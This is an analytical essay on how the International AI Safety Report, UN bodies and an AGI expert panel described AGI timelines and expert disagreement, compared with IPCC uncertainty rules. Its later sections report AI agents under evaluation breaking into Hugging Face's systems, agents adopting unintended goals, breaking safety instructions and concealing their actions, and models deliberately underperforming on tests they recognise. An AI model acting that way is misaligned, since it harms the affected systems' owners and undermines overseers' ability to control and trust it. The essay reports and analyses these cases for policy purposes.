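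The tasks are also longer than they sound, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. That is about 730 hours, or more than four months of full-time work at 40 hours a week. By the same count, the 24-day software task would take a person about 14 working weeks. The doubling time was about two and a half months for difficult science questions but 20 months for self-driving cars, so there is no single pace to extrapolate. The scenarios drew on published research and interviews with experts as well as the extrapolations.

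The fastest scenario describes something very close to AGI. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues rated AI on nine abilities, on a scale where 5 means roughly human level. Systems from late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. In the fastest scenario, AI scores 5 on seven abilities by 2030 and 4 on the other two, which are handling objects and robotics. The paper uses "AGI" only for a variant in which AI reaches 5 on all nine. But the definition in Bengio's earlier editions covers only cognitive tasks, so the fastest scenario would probably meet it. The 2026 chapter includes the four main scenarios but leaves out the OECD's variants, including those for AGI and superintelligence. An official could therefore read that systems matching people at cognitive tasks were plausible by 2030 without seeing them called AGI.

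### Where the probabilities are

Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, because they considered the future course of AI too uncertain. Bengio and colleagues did not assign any either, and wrote that there was "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

The OECD paper is more informative on this point. Hobbs and colleagues report that when they asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios, slower progress and continued progress. All the experts considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, which for some included superintelligence, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even within decades. This is compatible with "little expert consensus", since AI completes two-day software tasks in one middle scenario and 24-day tasks in the other. But the 2026 chapter doesn't mention that the experts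 expected outcomes in the middle of the range and simply did not rule out the two extremes, which would have been useful for officials to know.

Only nine people were interviewed, so the pattern is weak evidence about the whole field. Eight of them also had ties to the safety report. One was Bengio, six were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and one worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped run the report's secretariat. A broader OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios afterwards.

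The interviewers asked when, if ever, the experts expected AI to exceed human performance on most relevant abilities with little or no human input, which is close to asking for an AGI timeline. The published paper summarises the answers in words, without a table of dates.

The 2026 edition includes a few probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute. In the most relevant study, a pilot, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. The estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, because the experts' was already higher.

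These numbers are much more useful to an official than the phrase "some experts". A precaution worth taking only if the chance is above 15% would make sense on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. The conditional estimate also gives officials something to watch for, since the superforecasters would roughly double their estimate if AI started to beat researchers at month-long projects. However, the chapter doesn't report the spread around the medians, so readers cannot tell whether the experts largely agreed or were divided.

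The 20% and 8% figures also do not apply directly to the OECD's fastest scenario, because AI progress could triple in speed for two years without reaching human level by 2030, and vice versa. The other forecasts are narrower, and none of the chapter's probabilities is for the arrival of AGI. Experts gave an even chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level questions in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In the median scenario, they expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

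### Signs of a lean towards continued progress

The 2026 chapter makes some of the scenarios look more likely than others. The executive summary mentions energy as a possible reason for a slowdown, but in the technical supplement Bengio and colleagues conclude that energy bottlenecks will probably not stop compute from growing before the end of the decade. They reach a similar conclusion about chips, provided that investment continues. Money is therefore the more likely constraint. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million and the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so companies might cut back if revenue fell short of their expectations.

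The projections for compute also became steeper, though not consistently. The 2025 edition projected growth of about fourfold a year, and the 2026 edition about fivefold. Over five years, this small revision raises total growth from about 1,000-fold to about 3,000-fold, and the body of the 2026 chapter gives the higher figure. But according to the key points at the start of the same chapter, compute could grow "125-fold by 2030", which would take only three years at the fivefold rate. The two projections may have different starting points, but the 2026 edition does not explain the difference.

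Two other sentences come closer to an overall judgement. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues write that "most experts" expect AI to continue improving, a rough headcount that the 2024 passage on future progress lacked. In the chapter, they find the previous year's events largely consistent with the "rapid AI progress trajectories" in the previous edition. Checking the old range against events was helpful, but the check could not be strict because the 2025 summary had not defined how fast "rapid" was.

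The 2026 executive summary is less specific about loss of control. It drops the three-way split among experts, the phrase "the next several years", and the word "hypothetical", which the 2025 summary had applied to loss-of-control scenarios. It repeats that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, but adds that they are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

| Edition | Key sentence on future progress | What became more specific | What stayed open |
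|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's interim report, May 2024 | Experts "variously support the possibility" of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | Compute projections to 2026 | Rates, dates and the share of experts behind each view |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Compute to 2030; practical weaknesses; a rough period for loss of control | The same, although the chair's note leaned towards fast progress |
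| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | "similar exponential trends may apply in other domains" | Measured length of the tasks AI could complete | The January range, which the highlights and introduction did not revise |
| Bengio and colleagues, November 2025 | None in the foreword, which is about safeguards | Progress in managing risks | How well the safeguards worked |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Progress could "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically", or slow or plateau | A date, four described outcomes and a few probabilities | The probability of each scenario and of AGI |

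### Faster progress, or a better description of uncertainty?

The slow end of the range of possible progress moved down in 2026. In the 2024 and 2025 summaries, the lowest possibility was slow progress. In 2026 it was a plateau, with a stalled scenario that the OECD considered plausible. Descriptions of the fast end became more vivid, but the editions did not converge on faster progress, because they kept the slow end and did not start to call it unlikely.

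The other reading, that the editions only refined their description of uncertainty, fits their main sentences much better. All three full reports give a wide range of possible progress without identifying which part is most likely. The 2026 edition added a date and described what each outcome would look like. This is an improvement because officials can plan more concretely for an AI system that does a programmer's two-day task than for "rapid" progress. Bengio and colleagues therefore called contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", which is unusually firm language for a report without policy recommendations.

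It is harder to tell whether the experts themselves changed their minds, because the executive summaries contain no poll of the same people at two dates. The lead writers also changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions, so new wording might reflect a new writer's preference. Bengio had already shown in the o3 note that he leaned towards fast progress.

Comparing the range of speeds also hides a change in the level that AI would reach. In the scenario from Hobbs and colleagues where progress stalls, AI completes four-hour software tasks half the time in 2030. The first Key Update reported that leading systems had managed only 18-minute tasks about a year earlier. Even the most pessimistic 2026 scenario therefore involved tasks more than ten times as long as those AI could complete when Bengio's team was finishing the 2025 edition. Each edition measured slow and fast progress from its own starting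 point, so an official who compared only the summary sentences would have missed this change.

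## What the United Nations bodies said

The UN bodies wrote for 193 member states rather than for summits, as Bengio's team did. Outside the UN, 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives. Officials in those countries had reason to ask who would get access to AI and who would write its rules, as well as how fast it would advance. The UN Advisory Body discussed access and rules at length but covered the speed of AI progress only briefly.

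In an interim report in December 2023, its members proposed five principles for governing AI and seven functions for international institutions. The functions ranged from soft ones, such as scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus, to hard ones, such as setting and enforcing norms. After consulting more than 2,000 people, the members published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, and reaffirmed what they had written about risks in the interim report.

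The term "AGI" does not appear in the final report's executive summary, its chapter on risks or its discussion of a future agency. "Superintelligence" appears once, in a list of developments that might someday justify creating that agency, and the members added that today's systems showed no sign of superintelligence.

The UN bodies assumed that AI would change rapidly. They called its development "accelerating", expected their own survey of AI governance to be out of date within months, and thought the technology might look drastically different in five years. About the longer term, they wrote that they had met people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared mass unemployment or even extinction, and that they did not know which future was more likely. That disagreement is about whether AI will turn out well or badly, whereas Bengio's team described a disagreement about how quickly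 it will advance. Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 could still disagree about whether its effects will be good or bad.

The members then limited themselves to near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact". An official could easily have concluded that longer-term forecasts had no basis in science or fact.

The members made their strongest claim about AI progress when arguing for a small, adaptable AI office at the UN. They wrote that there was "a high probability of technical breakthroughs" that would dramatically change the available models, but gave no date, figure or source. Four months earlier, Bengio's team had written that breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable, and that a major one could take many years. The two statements may not conflict, because a breakthrough that changes which models people use need not bring AI close to human level. But the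 sceptics and the believers in scaling disagreed mainly about whether human-level AI needed a breakthrough, and an official who read both documents would have found opposite hints about how soon one might come.

### A poll about the next 18 months

The Advisory Body counted expert opinions, which Bengio's team had not done. At its request, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. Bengio's team published the interim report during the same two weeks, and it referred to "some experts" without saying how many.

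The envoy's office invited people from its own network and the Advisory Body's, then asked early respondents and regional groups to suggest others, especially from regions that discussions of AI often neglect. The sample was unusually well balanced, with 175 respondents from the UN's group of Western countries, 173 from the rest of the world, and almost the same ratio of men to women in each half. But it was not random, so it can't show what AI experts in general believed. About three quarters of the respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, and only a little over a third in training or developing AI systems.

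Two questions asked how the pace of change over the next 18 months would compare with that of the previous three.

| Expected pace | Technical change, such as new models | Adoption and use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially faster | 30% | 34% |
| Faster | 44% | 55% |
| The same | 21% | 10% |
| Slower | 5% | 0% |

This is a much clearer account of expert disagreement than any sentence in Bengio's interim report. An official could see that about three quarters of respondents expected faster technical change, a fifth expected no difference, and hardly anyone expected a slowdown.

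But the answers reveal very little about AGI timelines, because the questions were about changes in speed, not how far AI had to go. Someone who thought the current pace would lead to AGI by 2027 should have answered "the same", while someone who expected AGI in 2070 could have answered "faster" because the previous three months had been quiet. The 18-month period also ended in November 2025, only 14 months after the final report came out. One more question, about the probability of human-level AI by a few dates, would have given the UN AGI timelines from 68 countries.

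The respondents also rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm over the same period. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI overall would become substantially more serious or widespread. The most common specific concern was damage to the reliability of information (78%), followed by the use of AI in armed conflict (75%) and growing inequality (74%). Concern was lowest for the two unintended harms, which were AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended, including loss of human control (42%), and unintended interactions between AI systems (38%).

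This ranking may show only that most experts did not expect loss of control by November 2025. An expert who feared losing control of AI in 2030 had no reason to be very concerned about the next 18 months, and the poll couldn't distinguish that person from someone who thought it would never happen. An official might still take the ranking to mean that most experts considered loss of control a minor issue.

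The poll also shows that "some experts" can refer to fewer people than a reader would guess. The UN Advisory Body wrote that some experts expected companies to deploy AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, in 2025. It based this on written comments from one in six of the respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms. Judging by the poll's percentages, that is between 9 and 16 of the 348 respondents. They were right to point to agents, which the UN Scientific Panel later treated as one of the most important developments in the field.

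### Access, capacity and the rules

Of the final report's 100 pages, 26 cover the recommendations, five cover the gaps in existing governance, and about one covers the pace of technical change, including the charts from the poll.

The members described three kinds of gap: many countries had no part in the main international agreements, the agreements did not fit together, and governments and companies often failed to act on what they had signed. They found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. Three of their seven recommendations were about sharing skills, money and data, and they estimated that poorer countries needed $350 million to $1 billion a year to build their AI capacity. They held 18 expert discussions, and the one closest to the subject of timelines was about open-source AI and the direction of the technology.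 The others covered subjects such as farming, education, children and health.

These priorities were reasonable for a body whose job was to recommend ways of governing AI. A country without computers, engineers or a seat in the negotiations has a problem whether AGI is five years away or 50. But timing matters for some of the recommendations. One was to fund shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, such as ones that advise farmers in their own language. The case for this is stronger if the largest general-purpose models will remain poor at such work for a decade than if they will soon do it cheaply.

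### A scientific panel now and an agency perhaps later

The first recommendation was to create an international scientific panel of 30 to 50 people, initially for three to five years. It would write a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on using AI for the UN's development goals, and special reports on new risks. The panel would mainly summarise other people's research. The members took the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation as precedents, but thought no existing body was suitable to copy directly.

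According to the recommendation, the yearly report should identify "areas of scientific consensus on technology trends" and areas that need more research. These categories leave out questions on which experts have studied the evidence and still disagree, such as AGI timelines. The members did propose a yearly survey of experts on AI's risks. If the panel had used the survey to repeat the 2024 questions, governments could have seen whether expert opinion was changing.

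The Secretary-General had also asked the Advisory Body to consider a new international agency for AI, and some of the organisations it consulted wanted one with "muscle and teeth". For the time being, the members decided not to recommend an agency. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for giving one the power to monitor and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

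They listed three developments that might change this:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain
- AI systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI was becoming superintelligent.

They acknowledged that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. They therefore suggested that the scientific panel commission research on when a stronger institution would be necessary.

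Whether this was a good plan depends on AGI timelines, although the members never said so. A small office is enough for now if governments will have time to build something stronger later. One of the members' own precedents, the control of chemical weapons, suggests that this can take a very long time. They traced it from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, 94 years later. An official who expected AGI around 2060 might therefore accept the small office but want work on an agency to begin within a decade or two, while one who expected AGI by 2030 would want that work to begin immediately. The final report contains nothing that would help officials decide which date was more plausible.

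### The 2025 panel on AGI

In May 2025, another group of experts told the UN that AGI could be near. The group's chair was Jerome Glenn, chief executive of the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. According to the think tank's announcement of the group's report, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), AGI "could emerge within this decade", bringing faster scientific discovery but also a risk of losing control of AI and threats to humanity's existence.

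The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents, convened the group. The Council is not a UN assessment body, and unlike the later UN Scientific Panel, the group was not set up by member states. The group submitted its report to the Assembly's serving president, but that does not mean the Assembly commissioned or endorsed it. Nor was the report a scientific assessment, because the group used it to recommend policy: a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, a global observatory, a system for certifying that AGI is safe, and consideration of a UN convention and an international agency.

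The Advisory Body had turned down the idea of an agency only eight months earlier. AI had advanced since then, but the two groups also had different tasks and members. Glenn's group started from the subject of AGI, and its members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom had warned publicly about advanced AI. Tallinn had also sat on the Advisory Body. Only four months earlier, Bengio's International AI Safety Report had left open how fast AI would progress. The same person could therefore put his name to a very cautious text and a much more direct one within months without necessarily changing his mind, so officials have reason to be careful about treating the wording of either as a measure of what its contributors believed.

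The direct version is less precise than it sounds, because "could" does not give a probability. The group also defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across "a broad range of tasks", which is easier to achieve than the "all or almost all cognitive tasks" in Bengio's definition. Still, unlike the Advisory Body, the group told officials why timing mattered by giving a time period and connecting it to particular decisions.

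### One path in the July 2026 report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a mandate better suited to reporting disputes about timing. In its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, the members described their task as documenting scientific evidence, "consensus and disagreements". They used the term "AGI" once, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has shifted. They did not define the term, say when AGI might arrive, or report that experts disagree about the timing.

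They were much more definite than Bengio's team about the current pace of AI improvement, writing that it "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". They added that some achievements, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come significantly earlier than many experts predicted. The executive summary cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. If this continued, AI agents would soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks.

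The difference between doubling times of four and seven months grows quickly. After two years, tasks would be about 11 times as long with a seven-month doubling time and 64 times as long with a four-month one. After four years, they would be about 116 times as long with the slower doubling and about 4,100 times as long with the faster. That gap could cover most of the difference between a useful assistant and something like an independent researcher.

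A chart in the July report suggests where the range comes from. On one widely used measure, the doubling time was 6.6 months over the longer run and 4.6 months after October 2024. Forecasters must judge whether the recent speed-up will last, and they can reasonably disagree. The panel gave both rates without discussing which was more likely to continue.

The panel repeated Bengio's warning about memorised test answers and added that models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which could hide progress. More and more tests had also become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. These problems don't refute the claim that AI is accelerating, but they are a good reason for more caution about its speed than the main findings contain.

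The UN Scientific Panel wrote that the field was moving from reasoning models to networks of agents and "ultimately" to self-improving systems. Its chapter on the science of AI divides this progression into stages.

| Stage | What the panel expected |
|---|---|
| Short term | Larger models, widespread use of reasoning models, and early agents doing real-world tasks |
| Medium term | AI capable of causal reasoning, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for examining how AI works, and established governance frameworks |
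| Long term | Agents that organise and improve themselves, exponential acceleration of the technology, and AI deeply embedded as an economic actor |

None of the stages has a date, so the long term could be five years away or 50. The short term had arguably begun already, since the executive summary described the shift to agents as under way. The heading above the list includes the word "possible", but the stages follow a single path, with no alternative in which progress stalls. In February, Bengio and colleagues had given governments four scenarios for 2030, including one with a plateau, and had found little consensus on which was most likely. The UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chaired, cited that edition several times, but its July report does not include the four scenarios.

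The path also leaves out the main scientific dispute. In 2024, sceptics had argued that deep learning lacked causal reasoning and that more scaling would not supply it. In the UN's path, AI acquires causal reasoning in the medium term. The panel partly reflected the sceptics' view by expecting future systems to combine learning from data with explicit knowledge and models of the world. But it presented this as the next step in the technology, without mentioning that experts disagree about whether researchers know how to build such systems.

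The placement of established governance frameworks in the medium term, before self-improving agents, is also odd, because the panel's central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. If so, governments cannot be sure that the frameworks will be ready before the agents, and the order of the list reflects hope more than prediction.

The panel and the International AI Safety Report also seem to disagree about what might slow AI down. In July, the panel reported that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress. The International AI Safety Report had concluded in February that energy shortages would probably not stop growth in computing power before the end of the decade. Both can be true if shortages slow progress without stopping it, but an official comparing the two would have to work that out alone.

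At least one news story left out some of the panel's remaining caution. Olivia Le Poidevin reported that the panel "foresees" self-improving AI over time, and that the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling every four to seven months. The panel had called its trajectories possible, and had applied the doubling time only to certain software tasks. This is only one example, but it shows how a single undated path can be reported as a prediction, which would probably not happen with a list of competing scenarios.

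In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objected to the July report on different grounds, comparing its definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN Scientific Panel defined them as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning people or where the objectives come from. Salvaggio argued that this hides the responsibility of the companies that build AI, but acknowledged that the panel elsewhere blamed harm on design and deployment decisions.

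His criticism also applies to timelines, although he did not make that argument. How fast AI advances depends partly on how much companies invest and what governments allow. If officials read that "the field is advancing" towards self-improvement, they may think of AGI's arrival as something they can only prepare for, when their own decisions could bring it closer or push it back. A forecast of what would happen under different policies would be harder to write but more useful to them.

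### AI that helps to build AI

The chapter on agents comes closest to explaining how AI progress could speed up. The panel cited RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. Agents outperformed human researchers on tasks that took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Because AI had improved since those tests, the panel called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It also noted reports that AI developers were using AI to write 75% of their new code.

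This could produce a feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers build the next system sooner. The panel wrote that "some forecasters" expected the loop to accelerate progress. It added that this would make loss of control more likely, because people find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. The phrase "some forecasters" is the closest the July report comes to describing a disagreement about AGI timelines. The panel did not say what the other forecasters expected or why. Those forecasters might have pointed out that writing code is only one part of research, so a company whose AI writes all of its code could still have to wait for chips, experiments and new ideas.

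### Disagreement about the economy

The economics chapter shows that the panel could describe expert disagreement in detail. The forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which AI automates nearly all work. In that scenario, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once AI can do more than about 80% of tasks. AI that could automate nearly all work would have to be close to AGI or beyond it, but the panel did not say so or discuss when such AI might exist.

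The UN Scientific Panel also described a large survey in which economists forecast US productivity growth. Their median forecast for 2030 was 1.2% a year, rising to between 1.9% and 2% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was among forecasts for the same AI scenario, rather than between scenarios. The panel concluded in a footnote that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances".

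That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose two economists both expect productivity to grow by 1% a year if AI advances slowly and by 2% if it advances rapidly. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 90%. Their overall forecasts are 1.1% and 1.9%, only 0.8 percentage points apart, even though they disagree enormously about the pace of AI. The survey shows that the pace of AI explains little of the disagreement about productivity in 2030, but not that experts agree about the pace. An official who relied on the footnote might wrongly think that experts had settled that question.

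### What the panel listed as unknown

Near the end of the July report is a list of areas in which the panel could not yet draw confident scientific conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how much AI helps people outside governments misuse biology and chemistry
- how much energy, water and other resources AI uses over its whole life cycle
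- the effects of the global AI supply chain
- how well governance measures work in practice
- how AI affects individuals and societies over time.

The list does not include how fast AI will advance, or whether or when it will reach human level. Both questions affect most of the other entries. For example, economists cannot say much about jobs in 2035 without some idea of what AI will be able to do by then.

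The panel introduced these unknowns as examples, so it did not claim that everything else was certain. It also wrote that governing under uncertainty is normal. But a busy official could reasonably assume that scientists understand whatever the list omits. The missing entry, alongside confident statements about acceleration, makes the pace of AI look better understood than it was. The July report also does not update the 2024 poll, although the Advisory Body had recommended a yearly one.

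The members called the document preliminary and planned to publish shorter briefs before their first full report. The subjects they proposed included the environment, child safety, financial markets and the law, but not forecasting.

### The September brief on loss of control

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI changed the order of its work and made the incident the subject of its first brief, which it released on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarises the findings.

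In it, Bengio explained that researchers had long identified three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's more immediate explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

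The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio's 2024 interim report used the term for futures in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI. A single agent that people could not reliably stop could meet the new definition but fall far short of the old one, so an official who knew the earlier meaning might think something much worse had happened. The panel guarded against this misreading by separating what the incident showed from what more capable systems might do later.

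The panel did not predict a severe loss of control in that future, but it told officials directly that the uncertainty was not evidence that AI would remain controllable. This is better than saying that experts hold a range of views, which officials can take as permission to relax. The statement also gives no support to people who already expect a catastrophe.

The panel still does not give a probability, but it identified a problem that matters even to officials with no view about AGI timelines. It wrote that the problem is "not only a question of speed", because safeguards that work on today's agents might fail once agents can understand and plan around them. If so, slower progress would give governments more time but would not by itself make the safeguards work.

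The incident also bears on the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. In 2024, the Advisory Body had named this prospect as one of the conditions under which governments might need a stronger agency. In the September brief, the panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate self-governance. It did not recommend an agency because its mandate excludes recommendations.

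## How drafting rules shaped the disagreement readers saw

The UN Scientific Panel's mandate excluded recommendations, so its September brief made none. Other rules affected how each body described experts' disagreement. They determined who could write, who had the final say on wording, and whether people who still objected could put that on record. When the UK government published the rules for Bengio's report in February 2024, it said they were inspired by similar projects such as the IPCC. But the two processes are very different, mainly because governments approve the IPCC's summaries, while Bengio had the final say on his report.

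### How the IPCC gets from many views to one summary

The IPCC (2013) sets out its procedure in an appendix to its governing principles. The main steps are:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline, and governments agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses among them and should aim for a range of scientific views as well as a range of countries.
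3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to review it.
4. The authors revise the draft, and governments and experts have at least eight weeks to review the new version.
5. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on its "summary for policymakers".
6. Government delegates meet and approve the summary line by line. They accept the much longer chapters behind it as a whole, without negotiating each sentence.

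Governments therefore have the most control over the summary, the part that ministers are most likely to read. The authors check that the summary matches the chapters, but they may also change an accepted chapter to match the summary. Governments also argue over the outline. Oil-producing countries, for instance, have sometimes opposed references to fossil fuels.

Several IPCC rules protect minority views. Lead authors must record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who check that the authors handled comments fairly. If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. When governments cannot reach consensus on a report, the IPCC explains their differing views and records them on request. It also publishes the drafts, the reviewers'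 comments and the authors' replies, so readers can find out who requested a change and why the authors accepted or rejected it.

The IPCC's rules on sources would be awkward for a report on AGI timelines, because much of the argument about AGI takes place in blog posts and company announcements. Under these rules, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed research. They may use reports from companies and research institutes after checking their quality, but not blogs or social media, and generally not newspapers. The rules for Bengio's report were looser and allowed high-quality work that had not been peer reviewed, because the field was moving so fast.

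### The IPCC's calibrated language

The IPCC also controls the words that authors use for uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
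| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should choose the most informative term, or give numbers if they know enough to state a narrower range, such as 90–95%.

The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose one, authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, though there is no formula for combining them. Confidence is different from probability, so an author could have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

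Mastrandrea and colleagues say that when evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report the ratings for evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. These rules help to separate three meanings of "uncertain" that Bengio's interim report did not distinguish. A likelihood can express a forecaster's own doubt, "low agreement" expresses a dispute, and "limited evidence" comes closest to expressing shared ignorance.

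Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn in the guidance that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that they may stick too closely to estimates from earlier editions. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion. In Bengio's team, this would have produced something like the poll of contributors that the interim report lacked. They also encourage authors to describe unlikely outcomes at either end of the range (the "tails"), because these can still matter a great deal if they are severe enough.

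### Would the scale have helped with AGI?

None of the AI assessments applied a scale like this to its statements about future progress. Bengio's rules required his team to state where experts agreed, and where and why they disagreed, but did not give them a fixed vocabulary for doing so. His interim report defined risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it discussed the largest risks without giving probabilities.

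Adopting the IPCC's system would not have produced a probability for AGI either. The 2010 guidance has a ladder of six cases, depending on how much the authors know, and different claims about AI would belong on different rungs:

| Claim about AI | What authors know | What the guidance would call for |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive by a certain date | The term is ambiguous, and nobody understands the process well | Ratings for evidence and agreement, and an explanation of what the date depends on, but no confidence level |
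| AI will keep improving | The direction, but not the amount | A confidence level, if possible |
| Computing power for the largest models will grow by an amount within a certain range | A range, based on measurements | A likelihood or probability for the range, if possible |

On the IPCC's scale, which rates evidence and agreement separately, AGI timelines would probably have been rated "limited evidence, low agreement". That is shorter than what Bengio's team wrote in 2024, and it distinguishes a lack of evidence from disagreement among experts, but it would not have helped a finance ministry decide whether to prepare for AGI by 2030.

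There is a case for publishing numbers even where the IPCC would not. Officials have to act on some probability, and if experts don't give them one, they will use their own, perhaps without noticing. With numbers, readers can also compare editions and check later which experts were right. The writers need not agree on one figure, because they could report that one group of experts puts the chance at about 5% and another at about 50%.

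The main objection to numerical probabilities is that readers may mistake them for measurements. An expert who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30% may have no method for arriving at that figure, and printing it in a report with nominees from 30 countries could make it seem more reliable than it is. Averaging the estimates of two opposed camps could also produce "about as likely as not", a view none of the experts holds. And the likelihood scale is too coarse for some decisions, because a 5% chance and a 30% chance are both "unlikely".

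These objections are strong against a single official probability for AGI but much weaker against a survey. "Half of the experts surveyed put the chance at 20% or more" describes experts' opinions, so it can be true even if they are bad at predicting AI. The 2026 edition moved toward this approach by reporting median forecasts, one of which was conditional on AI outperforming human researchers. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend assessing a condition and its consequence separately. This suits AI well because experts may agree on what would follow from a breakthrough without agreeing on whether it is coming.

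### Bengio's final say

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for Bengio's report in 33 short paragraphs. As chair, Bengio had the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. His writers drafted the text, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments commented on it in at least two meetings. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute collected the comments, coordinated the edits, and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers.

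Bengio and the secretariat had to seek agreement among the Panel's members. If they failed, Bengio decided. The members then received a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

This arrangement made it possible to write a report in about six months and prevented governments from blocking a sentence about extremely rapid progress, as they can try to do when approving an IPCC summary. But it put a great deal of trust in one person, Bengio, who had already taken a side in the argument about scaling. An IPCC author with strong views has to satisfy review editors, and anyone can read the exchange afterwards. The UK government asked for an open process but did not require Bengio to publish drafts, comments or replies.

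The rules also reserved the right to record a dissent for the Panel. Writers and senior advisers did not have this right, although they included scientists with opposing views. Among the senior advisers were Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about AI that surpasses people, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Either could complain to Bengio about a sentence on the pace of progress, but neither was guaranteed space in the report to record his objection.

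According to the UK government (2025), the first full edition followed the same principles. By the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio and colleagues were describing the Panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", and they repeated this in the 2026 edition. When describing how they wrote that edition, they said they considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate", but did not mention seeking agreement among the Panel's members, an explicit aim in 2024.

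### The "Differing views" page

The interim report has a page near the end headed "Differing views", where Bengio printed the objections that remained after the Panel saw the near-final version. The Panel had 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Only one, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, contributed to the page.

Seoighe first objected that the report's tone was excessively negative. The report stated that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to cover how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of reliable information, how different kinds of regulation could reduce the risks, and how to assess effects on human rights before anyone builds a system.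 He called the omission of human rights assessments significant.

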